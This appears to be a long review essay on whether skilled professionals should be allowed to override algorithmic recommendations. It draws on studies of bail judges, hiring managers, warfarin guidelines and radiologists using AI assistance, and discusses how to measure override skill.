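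They then repeated the exercise for only the defendants whose risk scores fell at or below a cutoff. An algorithm that releases everyone up to the cutoff has the same misconduct rate as that whole group, so the researchers needed only the group's average, not each detained person's missing outcome. They estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent among the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. By varying the cutoff, they estimated the misconduct rate under the algorithm at release rates from about 70 to 100 percent.

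Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If *M*<sub>j</sub> is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* releases, and *M*<sub>s(j)</sub> is the rate the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants, the effect of the judge's discretion is

Δ*M*<sub>j</sub> = *M*<sub>j</sub> − *M*<sub>s(j)</sub>.

A positive value means the judge did worse than the algorithm. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from strictness. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but jails more of them, will override it often and still score zero.

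This comparison differs slightly from a test of a mandate, because a mandate would also impose the algorithm's release rate of about 84 percent. The judges' own rates ranged from just above 70 percent to more than 95 percent, and the study does not establish which rate is best.

### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

Judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. These estimates come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the published article gives the same 90 and 10 percent figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

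The comparison with chance is the least certain of these results. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. If these figures are accurate, the people judges jailed posed less risk on the whole than those they released. But the 14.7 percent has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be due to estimation error. The standard error on the 69 percent is 14 points, which makes a true share of 45 percent quite possible. The 90 percent is more certain, with a standard error of 6 points, and it barely changed when the researchers changed how they drew the line or weighted offences by their social cost. A more sophisticated algorithm outperformed 95 percent of judges.

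If reducing misconduct is all that matters, a mandate would on average be better than full discretion here. But the judges varied widely. After adjusting for shifts, the researchers found a gap of 6.6 percentage points in misconduct between judges near the top and bottom of the range, though some of that gap is sampling noise.

Luck does not explain all of the difference. The researchers could split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose early record predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's later had a rate 0.69 points above it, on average. An employer with such records could therefore expect past performance to help predict future performance.

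Classifying individuals would still be difficult. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases and overrode the algorithm in roughly 110 of them, yet Angelova and colleagues considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. They could estimate how many judges were skilled much better than they could identify which ones were. Since three and a half years of court records were too few to assess most judges individually, a hospital is unlikely to learn much about a particular nurse from a few months of rejected alerts.

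### What a personnel file would have revealed

To see whether any recorded trait was associated with skill at overriding the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise, so a judge with an 85 percent probability of doing worse would count as high-skill. As a group, the high-skill judges still reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill judges increased it by 3.5 points.

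The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a judge's skill and years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, holding a law degree, or having worked as a prosecutor. High-skill judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. A court that let only its senior judges override the algorithm, or barred those who did so most often, would have had no evidence that it was choosing the right people.

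The one exception was police work, as former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The researchers suggest that policing may train people to decide fast without weighing alternatives, but the evidence for any link between police work and skill is weak. The standard error is 11.8 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly 50 points. The researchers also tested eight characteristics, and if none were related to skill and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about a third of the time.

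The null results are also weak evidence, because a study of only 62 judges could easily miss a moderate benefit from experience. The study gives employers no reason to assume that senior staff are better at overriding algorithms, but it does not show that seniority and override skill are unrelated among judges in this city, let alone among nurses or plant operators.

### How the skilled judges used what the algorithm lacked

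High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar criminal histories. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from only the information the algorithm used. If the judges had decided as their model predicted, the two groups would have had almost identical misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. In reality, the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from information the algorithm did not use.

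Some of that information was in the report itself, which lists facts the algorithm ignores. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had other warning signs that a court officer had noted, though these do predict misconduct.

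Low-skill judges were also 9.9 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to demand money bail from defendants with the same risk score. High-skill judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with a victim. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money troubles, and less on demographic facts such as race.

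A third difference was how judges reacted after hearing the case of a defendant whom police had arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. That arrest gives almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually granted the release. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

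Angelova and colleagues rightly describe all of this as suggestive. When they added the facts coded from the reports to their model, it still accounted for almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. Something else that they could not identify helped those judges. They propose teaching judges which facts matter and building the useful ones into the algorithm. Building them in would reduce the need for discretion, because a skilled judge would have less to add.

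The finding that 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm should not be applied to other workplaces. Judges in this court had unusually little chance to learn anything useful that the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely included any questions to the defendant. A nurse who can examine a patient has more chance to notice what a system has missed. The estimate is also imprecise, because 10 percent amounts to about six judges, and given the standard error the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent.

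### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Hiring data also have missing outcomes, since no one can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that fill low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The ratings were informative, since new workers stayed about 25 percent longer after a firm introduced the test.

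Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 percent less time. These workers did not make up for their shorter stays by producing more per hour.

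The firms' data don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at groups of applicants with at least as many greens as vacancies, and the pattern held. They also had no outcomes for applicants who were never hired, but they could partly fill this gap with applicants who were passed over one month but hired there in a later one. Among these, greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens also stayed longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but only by 4 percent, and that estimate is uncertain.

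These findings support limits on exceptions, but they do not show that managers differ in override skill. Managers who made more exceptions would end up with worse hires even if every exception did the same harm. A firm could respond with a uniform cap, but it would need an analysis closer to the one for judges to learn whether some managers' exceptions were worth keeping. Hoffman and colleagues warn that restricting discretion could be a mistake for managers with valuable private information, and that a manager's judgment may matter more in complex jobs.

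### When nobody knows which overrides were right

Doctors override written guidelines as well as software, and a long-running study of one guideline shows how much an assessment of these overrides can depend on an unmeasured harm. The study concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The drug warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Guidelines published from 2006 recommend choosing patients for warfarin by their CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

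*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) provides strong evidence for requiring physicians to follow a guideline. The study covered nearly 5,800 physicians in the American health system for veterans. Even physicians who mentioned the stroke-risk score in their notes departed from the warfarin guideline in more than 40 percent of cases. The researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate which patients warfarin would help most, and concluded that these estimates did not justify most of the departures. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18 percent more strokes for each bleed caused. A better guideline, based on all the trial evidence about who benefits, would have prevented 24 percent more.

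The researchers could not determine from the trials which patients warfarin would cause to bleed. Five years later, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) examined two possibilities in a conference presentation, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* The extra bleeding warfarin causes might be unrelated to how much a patient stands to gain from the drug, or it might be proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding, which tends to be higher in the patients who would gain most. None of the physicians in their simulation did better than the score under the first assumption, but more than 90 percent did under the second.

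A hypothetical example illustrates the reversal. Suppose warfarin would prevent six strokes per 100 frail, elderly patients with a high score, and that a stroke and a bleed are equally bad. If the drug causes two extra bleeds per 100 in all patients, a physician who withholds it is making a mistake. If it instead doubles each patient's bleeding risk, and these patients already have a risk of 8 in 100, it causes eight extra bleeds per 100 and the same decision is right.

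Abaluck and colleagues now conclude that strict adherence to the score could produce worse outcomes than choosing patients for treatment at random. Physicians appeared to be weighing bleeding risk, which the score ignores. The later work removes the study's earlier support for a mandate, but it doesn't show that the physicians were right, because nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. An employer that graded these physicians by counting strokes would have marked down those who were preventing bleeds. A hospital could make a similar mistake with sepsis alerts if it tracks missed infections more carefully than the harm from unnecessary fluids.

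Other evidence suggests that departing from a guideline can reflect knowledge. Angelova and colleagues cite a finding by Finkelstein and co-authors that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more about the treatment.

### One guideline for radiologists of unequal skill

Even when everyone agrees about the outcomes, a uniform rule can also do harm if the experts who must follow it vary in ability. Angelova and colleagues cite several studies that show this for strict guidelines, including a 2022 study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu.

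A hypothetical pair of radiologists illustrates why. Each reads 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia. As in the earlier sepsis example, a missed infection costs 9 units and an unnecessary treatment costs 1. The better radiologist diagnoses pneumonia 100 times and is always right. If limited to 100 diagnoses, the weaker one would find 60 of the infections, miss 40 and treat 40 healthy people, at a cost of 400 units. If the weaker radiologist diagnosed pneumonia in 200 patients, they would find 85 infections, miss 15 and treat 115 healthy people, at a cost of 250 units.

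| Diagnoses required of each | Cost for the better radiologist | Cost for the weaker radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 200 | 100 | 250 |

Given their different skills, the two radiologists ought to behave differently. The weaker one diagnoses twice as many people as the better one. A manager might see this as unjustified variation, but a guideline that held both to 100 diagnoses would add 150 units of harm, and one that held both to 200 would add 100.

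This is an argument against making experts act alike. It does not settle whether either radiologist should defer to an automated system, because requiring them to defer would help both if the system read X-rays better than either of them in the cases they disagreed on. The argument does mean that an employer cannot judge skill by how closely someone's decisions match the average. Angelova and colleagues avoided that error by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

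### Recommendations change decisions without a mandate

All of these studies treat an override as a decision made freely. A recommendation can influence staff even when they may reject it, as happened in Kentucky. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter entry on the research, explains that judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011. After that date they also received recommendations, but only in cases with scores below a cutoff. The prediction stayed the same and only the advice was new. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to isolate the effect of the advice, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. (The paper has not settled on a figure for long: Albright's draft of March 2024 put the increase at 50 percent.)

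The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so better information cannot explain the change. Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of certain mistakes. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the algorithm is less exposed to blame than one who overrode it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of penalties predicts this behaviour, although in Kentucky the penalty existed without an employer making it a rule.

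Public pressure can work the same way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that bail judges facing a contested election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A court that counted overrides in the month before an election would have recorded more agreement with the algorithm, with little sign that decisions had improved.

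Such effects may be small across all cases, and some may fade. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have had a "modest or nonexistent" effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's result is compatible with this because it concerns only marginal cases. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that a risk tool in Kentucky changed how judges set bail, but that the judges gradually returned to their old habits. An employer that measures overrides soon after introducing a system may therefore be measuring a temporary response.

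According to the same 2026 review, researchers have studied the accuracy of the tools more than how judges use their recommendations. Recent field research outside the courts has begun to study individual differences directly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a 2025 experiment in which Krakowski and colleagues worked with the sales force of a multinational drug company to test whether firms should tailor AI assistance to each person's cognitive preferences. A firm could answer that question without learning whose rejections of the AI's advice were correct.

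## How AI assistance affects individual radiologists

Researchers can check every answer radiologists give about a chest X-ray against those of an expert panel, whereas a bail court never learns how the defendants it detained would have behaved. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which 140 radiologists read X-rays drawn from 324 patients, with and without help from an AI system. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. The AI system, a research model called CheXpert, supplied its own probability for each finding.

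The experiment had two designs. In one, 107 radiologists who worked for companies that read images remotely each assessed 30 patients with AI and 30 different patients without it. They never saw a patient twice, so they could not remember an earlier answer. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group assessed the same 60 patients with and without AI, in sessions two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's answers about the same patient.

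### Gains and losses

Five chest radiologists with at least ten years' experience set the standard, and the average of their probabilities counted as the correct answer. A radiologist's absolute error is the distance between his or her probability and the panel's. The treatment effect is

unassisted error − assisted error,

so a positive number means that AI helped. If the panel's answer is 80, a radiologist who answers 60 alone and 70 with AI has cut the error from 20 points to 10, a treatment effect of 10.

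Across all 15 findings, the estimated effects of AI assistance on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points, so some became less accurate with AI. Their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effects look small partly because many of the questions were easy. By the panel's standard, none of the 324 patients had a lesion or a fractured shoulder, and only one had a collapsed lung. For the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from −8.914 to 5.563 points.

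Raw results would have exaggerated these differences. A radiologist who happened to get harder patients with AI than without it would seem to have lost accuracy because of the AI. Among 140 people, the largest measured loss probably combines a real loss with bad luck. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with statistical shrinkage, which moves each result towards the group average, and moves imprecise results furthest:

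adjusted effect = *w* × measured effect + (1 − *w*) × group average.

The weight *w* is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the variance due to noise. Suppose the group average is zero, the true effects have a variance of 1, and the noise in one radiologist's result has a variance of 2. Then *w* is one third, and a measured gain of 3 points becomes an estimated gain of 1 point. The published ranges already include this correction, but each adjusted figure is still a best guess, and the radiologist at 1.440 may not be the one who truly gained most.

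Yu and colleagues split 136 of the radiologists at the median effect to show how much a perfect predictor could achieve. The upper half gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half lost 0.36, a gap of 0.83 points. They report that this gap is highly significant, but the test is weak evidence that radiologists differ, because splitting any varied set of numbers into high and low halves produces a gap. The adjusted ranges are better evidence. If the results had varied only as much as noise would produce, shrinkage would have moved everyone's estimate to the average.

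### Traits that a hospital has on file

None of three recorded traits predicted who would benefit. The table gives the average treatment effect, in points, across all findings.

| Trait | Radiologists without it | Radiologists with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years' experience | 0.204 | −0.002 | 0.38 |
| Specialty in chest radiology | 0.066 | 0.121 | 0.81 |
| Previous use of AI tools | −0.057 | 0.138 | 0.47 |

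Yu and colleagues also combined the traits in a model, fitted it to half of the radiologists and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.070 points, slightly less than the 0.091 points gained by the rest.

These null results are not conclusive. The p-value implies that the advantage of the less experienced radiologists could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7 points, and the top of that range is not far below the 0.83-point gap that a perfect predictor would find. The study gives a hospital no grounds for choosing by seniority, but it does not rule out a useful link between experience and the effect of AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of its senior authors, argued in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that AI systems should be personalised because "some are helped while others are hurt".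 To do so, a hospital would first have to identify which radiologists AI helps and which it hurts.

### The false link between weakness and benefit

Because of regression to the mean, a careless analysis will show weaker readers gaining more from AI even when they do not. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, because bad luck contributed to their first score. A larger gain for weaker readers is still plausible, since they have more errors to correct.

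Suppose four radiologists each have a true error of 10 points, with or without AI. On a small set of patients read without AI, two of them have a measured error of 12 by chance and the other two have 8. When they read with AI, these chance differences even out and both pairs average 10.

| | Unassisted error, first patients | Unassisted error, new patients | Assisted error | Benefit using first patients | Benefit using new patients |
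|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky pair | 12 | 10 | 10 | +2 | 0 |
| Lucky pair | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 |

Measuring radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on the same patients can make AI appear to help weak readers and harm strong ones, because chance affects both measurements. Split sampling avoids this by measuring skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. Bad luck on the first set doesn't affect a radiologist's results on the second, so the false link between low skill and greater benefit disappears.

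When Yu and colleagues used the same patients to measure both radiologists' unassisted error and the benefit of AI assistance, each additional point of error appeared to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit. When they measured unassisted error only on other patients, the figure fell to 0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.25. Most of the apparent link therefore came from using the same patients for both measurements.

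Yu and colleagues report that, after they corrected for testing 15 findings, radiologists' error without AI did not significantly predict how much they benefited from it on any single finding. But their supplementary table gives a corrected p-value of 0.038 for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, below the usual 0.05 threshold, so weaker readers may have gained somewhat more on that question.

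Smaller studies are especially prone to this problem. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* compares two radiologists. Only the one with the lower unassisted score improved significantly with a model's help. The paper suggests this may reflect a "ceiling effect" among skilled readers, but luck alone could produce the same result.

### Good readers usually stay good

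Radiologists' accuracy without AI was a good predictor of their accuracy with it, but a poor predictor of who would benefit from it. Each additional point of unassisted error was associated with about 0.75 points of additional assisted error. Both results can hold because radiologists differed much more in skill than in how AI affected them. For example, if AI raises one radiologist's error from 8 points to 9 and lowers another's from 12 to 11, the first is still more accurate.

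Based on the 0.75 figure, weaker readers may also catch up a little, by about 0.25 points for each point they are behind. The direct estimate of that extra benefit was only 0.08, but its confidence interval just reaches 0.25, so weaker readers could still benefit modestly more.

### When the AI is wrong

The effect of assistance depended heavily on the AI's accuracy. When CheXpert's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, assistance reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.68 points. When it was 20 to 40 points off, assistance increased their errors by 1.5 points, and when it was more than 80 points off, by 16.8. Only 371 assessments fell in this last group, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

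This suggests that radiologists could not reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. Yu and colleagues caution that the result does not show how the AI misled them, because the study used the system's real predictions, and the cases it got badly wrong may have been unusual in other ways. A hospital also cannot use the size of the AI's error to decide which radiologists, or even which patients, should have AI assistance, because nobody knows it when the radiologist reads the X-ray, although the AI's stated probability is available then.

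### How radiologists combine AI with their own judgement

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used that probability to work out when assistance helps. They ran the experiment that produced the data Yu and colleagues used, and their own analysis covers 227 radiologists. The analysis includes a third design, in which 35 radiologists read 50 patients' images without AI and then again with it. The main results concern two broad types of finding, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

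CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists on these findings. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved about 18 percent closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their error did fall by 4 percent when they saw the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert uses only the X-ray, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked.

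About 48 percent of radiologists did better with AI, but about half would do better by chance even if AI had no effect on anyone. The figure alone is therefore not evidence that some people are suited to AI and others are not.

To find out why the average did not improve, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly. Their model uses odds, so that a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4:

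log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(AI factor) + *d* × log(own odds).

The AI factor is the amount by which the AI's prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI factor (*b* = 1) and their own reading (*d* = 1). The radiologists had an estimated *b* of 0.26 and *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. For example, if a radiologist puts a finding at 20 percent and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight, the ideal answer is odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A radiologist with the estimated weights would answer 34 percent.

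Radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. This wastes good advice, but it cannot explain why AI made some assessments worse, because an assessment that moves too little in the right direction still improves. Those assessments got worse because radiologists also treated the AI's advice as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

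Radiologists can misinterpret an AI's prediction if they treat it as independent of what they have already seen. Suppose a finding occurs in 10 percent of patients and the AI gives this patient a 30 percent chance of having it. Taken alone, that is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow, and the AI usually gives 60 percent for scans with such a shadow, then 30 percent is reassuring and should make the radiologist less concerned. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5 percent of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent implied an update in the wrong direction. AI assistance increased the average error in those cases.

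On average, AI assistance helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range. Some radiologists relied on the AI much more than others.

### When a case should go to the AI alone

If radiologists use AI poorly, a hospital might do better to divide the cases than to show everyone the output. Agarwal and colleagues considered a policy that looks at the AI's prediction and then assigns the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. The best choice is the one that minimises

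*m* × *V* + *C*,

where *m* is the dollar cost of a missed finding, *V* is the expected harm from errors, measured in missed findings, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. They set *C* at $10 when a radiologist reads the case and at zero when the AI decides alone.

Suppose that for a certain kind of case, the AI's errors do as much harm as 5 missed findings per 100 patients, and a radiologist's errors do as much harm as 2. Using the radiologist instead of the AI prevents the equivalent of 3 missed findings per 100 patients. At $10 per patient, this is worthwhile only if a missed finding costs more than about $333.

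For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. If the cost were very high, radiologists would take part in 51 percent of cases and would read most of those without seeing the AI's output. Cases where the AI's prediction was confidently negative would be left to the AI, because radiologists did worse than the AI alone even when they saw its output. Uncertain cases would go to radiologists. Dividing cases this way would produce fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything, and would save about $4.90 of their time per patient.

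Such a policy requires radiologists to defer to the AI on some cases and bans them from consulting it on others. A hospital can apply it without knowing which radiologists are skilled. But Agarwal and colleagues averaged the harm from errors over all radiologists, so the policy could assign the AI some cases that the best radiologists would read better.

The result also depends on the experiment's design. Participants saw 50 example predictions beforehand but had no long-term experience with CheXpert, and better training might make assistance worthwhile. The analysis considers one finding at a time, but a real X-ray can show several. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only the uncertain ones. Accuracy here means agreement with the five experts, who could be wrong.

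### What later studies add

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found a possible predictor in the same data. Martin counted yes-or-no answers rather than errors in probability, and measured each radiologist's calibration, which is how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 96 percent confident on average and right 90 percent of the time has a gap of 6 points. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on other patients to avoid regression to the mean.

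The relationship between radiologists' accuracy alone and their benefit from AI did not quite reach statistical significance (p = 0.052). But among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Both differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points. It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would make better use of advice.

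The finding is fragile, though. Neither link was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to approximate Yu and colleagues' sample, and the link with calibration was not significant when Martin measured calibration in more detail. The finding also comes from the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication. Even if the finding holds, a hospital would have to test radiologists' calibration, because it is not already recorded.

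Studies of other AI systems differ on who gains. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), all eight pathologists improved with a newer model, and their combined accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent. Juniors gained 12.5 percentage points and seniors 4.4. Regression to the mean does not explain that difference, because seniority was fixed before anyone read a slide. But eight people are too few to show how juniors in general respond, and the results may not apply to radiologists because pathologists examine tissue rather than X-rays.

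*The virtual reference radiologist* reports that correct readings rose from 181 to 188 out of 240 with AI assistance, though chance could account for the overall gain. The least experienced radiologists improved most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI assistance for juniors, seniors or radiologists as a whole.

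Juniors may not catch up with seniors even where AI helps them more. A review of fracture studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that juniors with AI did worse than seniors with AI, but the difference was significant only after adjusting for the type of scan.

A hospital cannot assume that the results for CheXpert apply to the tool it has bought. A more accurate system produces fewer errors that could mislead its users, so it may help nearly all of them.

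### Benefiting from AI and overriding it well

None of these studies measures how well radiologists judge when to override the AI. They measure treatment effects, which compare a radiologist with AI to the same radiologist without it. Evaluating a deference rule requires comparing a radiologist who may override the AI with the AI alone. The two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays for a single finding, and the AI alone would read 90 of them correctly.

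| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 80 | 94 |
| Overrides when using AI | 6 | 9 |
| Correct overrides | 2 | 6 |
| Correct with AI | 88 | 93 |
| Benefit from AI | +8 | −1 |
| Compared with always following the AI | −2 | +3 |

Radiologist A benefits greatly from AI but would do even better by always following it, because A's overrides do more harm than good. AI makes Radiologist B slightly worse, because B sometimes gives up a correct answer to follow a wrong output. Yet two thirds of B's overrides are correct, and B would lose three correct diagnoses if required to defer. If a hospital let only the radiologist who benefits more from AI override it, it would choose the wrong person.

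The experiment could provide some information about overrides because the Vietnamese radiologists assessed the same patients with and without AI. A researcher could look for cases in which they disagreed with the AI and kept their own view. The main design has no such paired answers. Even the Vietnamese radiologists would each have few informative disagreements, because each assessed only 60 patients and most findings were absent.

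Hospital records cover far more cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used an AI system that detects blood clots in the lungs. After five years of use, individual radiologists still differed widely in how often they disagreed with it. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and that rate hardly changed. These figures measure how often radiologists override the system, but not how often they are right to do so.

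## Measuring which staff should defer

An employer that wants to exempt skilled operators from a deference rule has to identify them. Seniority and similar recorded traits did little to identify skilled bail judges or radiologists, so the employer would need a new measurement. It could ask staff about their attitudes to automation, test whether their confidence tracks their accuracy, or score their overrides directly.

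### Questionnaires about trust and complacency

Questionnaires on propensity to trust measure how ready people generally are to rely on machines. In one, people rate six statements, such as "Technology is reliable", from 1 to 5. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave it to 223 dermatologists who also classified images of skin lesions with advice from an AI system. Dermatologists who scored one point higher trusted the system more and, through that trust, moved about 2.4 percentage points further towards its answer, on a scale where 100 means adopting it completely.

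The extra reliance extended to both good and bad advice. Each additional point on the questionnaire, again through trust, raised the share of wrong first answers that dermatologists corrected after good advice by about 2.5 percentage points. It also lowered the share of right first answers that they kept after bad advice by about 3 percentage points. An employer could therefore use the questionnaire to guess who will follow a system more often, but not who will override it well. Even the first guess would be poor, because trust in the system explained only about 6 percent of the variation in reliance. The dermatologists also rated their trust after using the system, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task had gone.

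Need for cognition, the enjoyment of demanding thought, had no significant relationship with trust or reliance among these dermatologists, although it seems more relevant because someone who likes hard problems might check an output more carefully.

Complacency questionnaires are meant to predict who will fail to monitor an automated system. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, tested an older scale on 475 online workers. One of its statements is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Statements that measure the same trait should get similar answers, and researchers usually want a consistency score (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.7. Three of the scale's four parts scored below 0.4.

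Merritt and colleagues wrote new statements about monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." These were more consistent, at 0.77, and people who agreed with them expected to monitor a self-driving car or an autopilot less often (a correlation of −0.38). But the statements are almost the same as the questions about expected monitoring, and nobody in the study monitored an automated system. Merritt and colleagues warn that commercial pilots and other professionals may answer differently.

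A person who answers consistently in one sitting may still score differently next month, and neither study tested anyone twice. Results are also hard to compare across studies. Researchers most often use their own scales, many with a single question, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

Attitudes to AI have some connection with behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its errors. People also corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, and an employer could remove that extra effort without surveying staff about their attitudes.

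### Does confidence track accuracy?

A second kind of test asks operators how sure they are of each answer and compares this with how often they are right. An operator who is 75 percent sure of every answer and right 75 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to defend. A colleague who is also right 75 percent of the time might be 90 percent sure of half his answers and 60 percent sure of the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. His confidence is useful because it separates his stronger answers from his weaker ones.

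Good calibration alone does not justify an override. Suppose an operator is 80 percent sure of a yes-or-no answer, and is right 80 percent of the time when she is that sure. A system that is right 90 percent of the time then disagrees with her. If their errors are independent, the chance that she is right and the system wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Exactly one of them must be right, so the probability that she is right is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent. A test of her unaided confidence would not show whether she lowers it this far when the system disagrees.

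Confidence predicts whether people accept advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) cites research in which more confident people were less likely to accept a contrary recommendation, but adds that confidence is rarely well calibrated to accuracy. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on personal finance in which people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the session went on, although all the advice they received was appropriate.

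Improving people's self-assessment may not make them better at handling wrong advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a study in which 249 online participants solved logic problems and some received a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their performance, the tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14. It had almost no effect on how many problems people got right when the AI was wrong.

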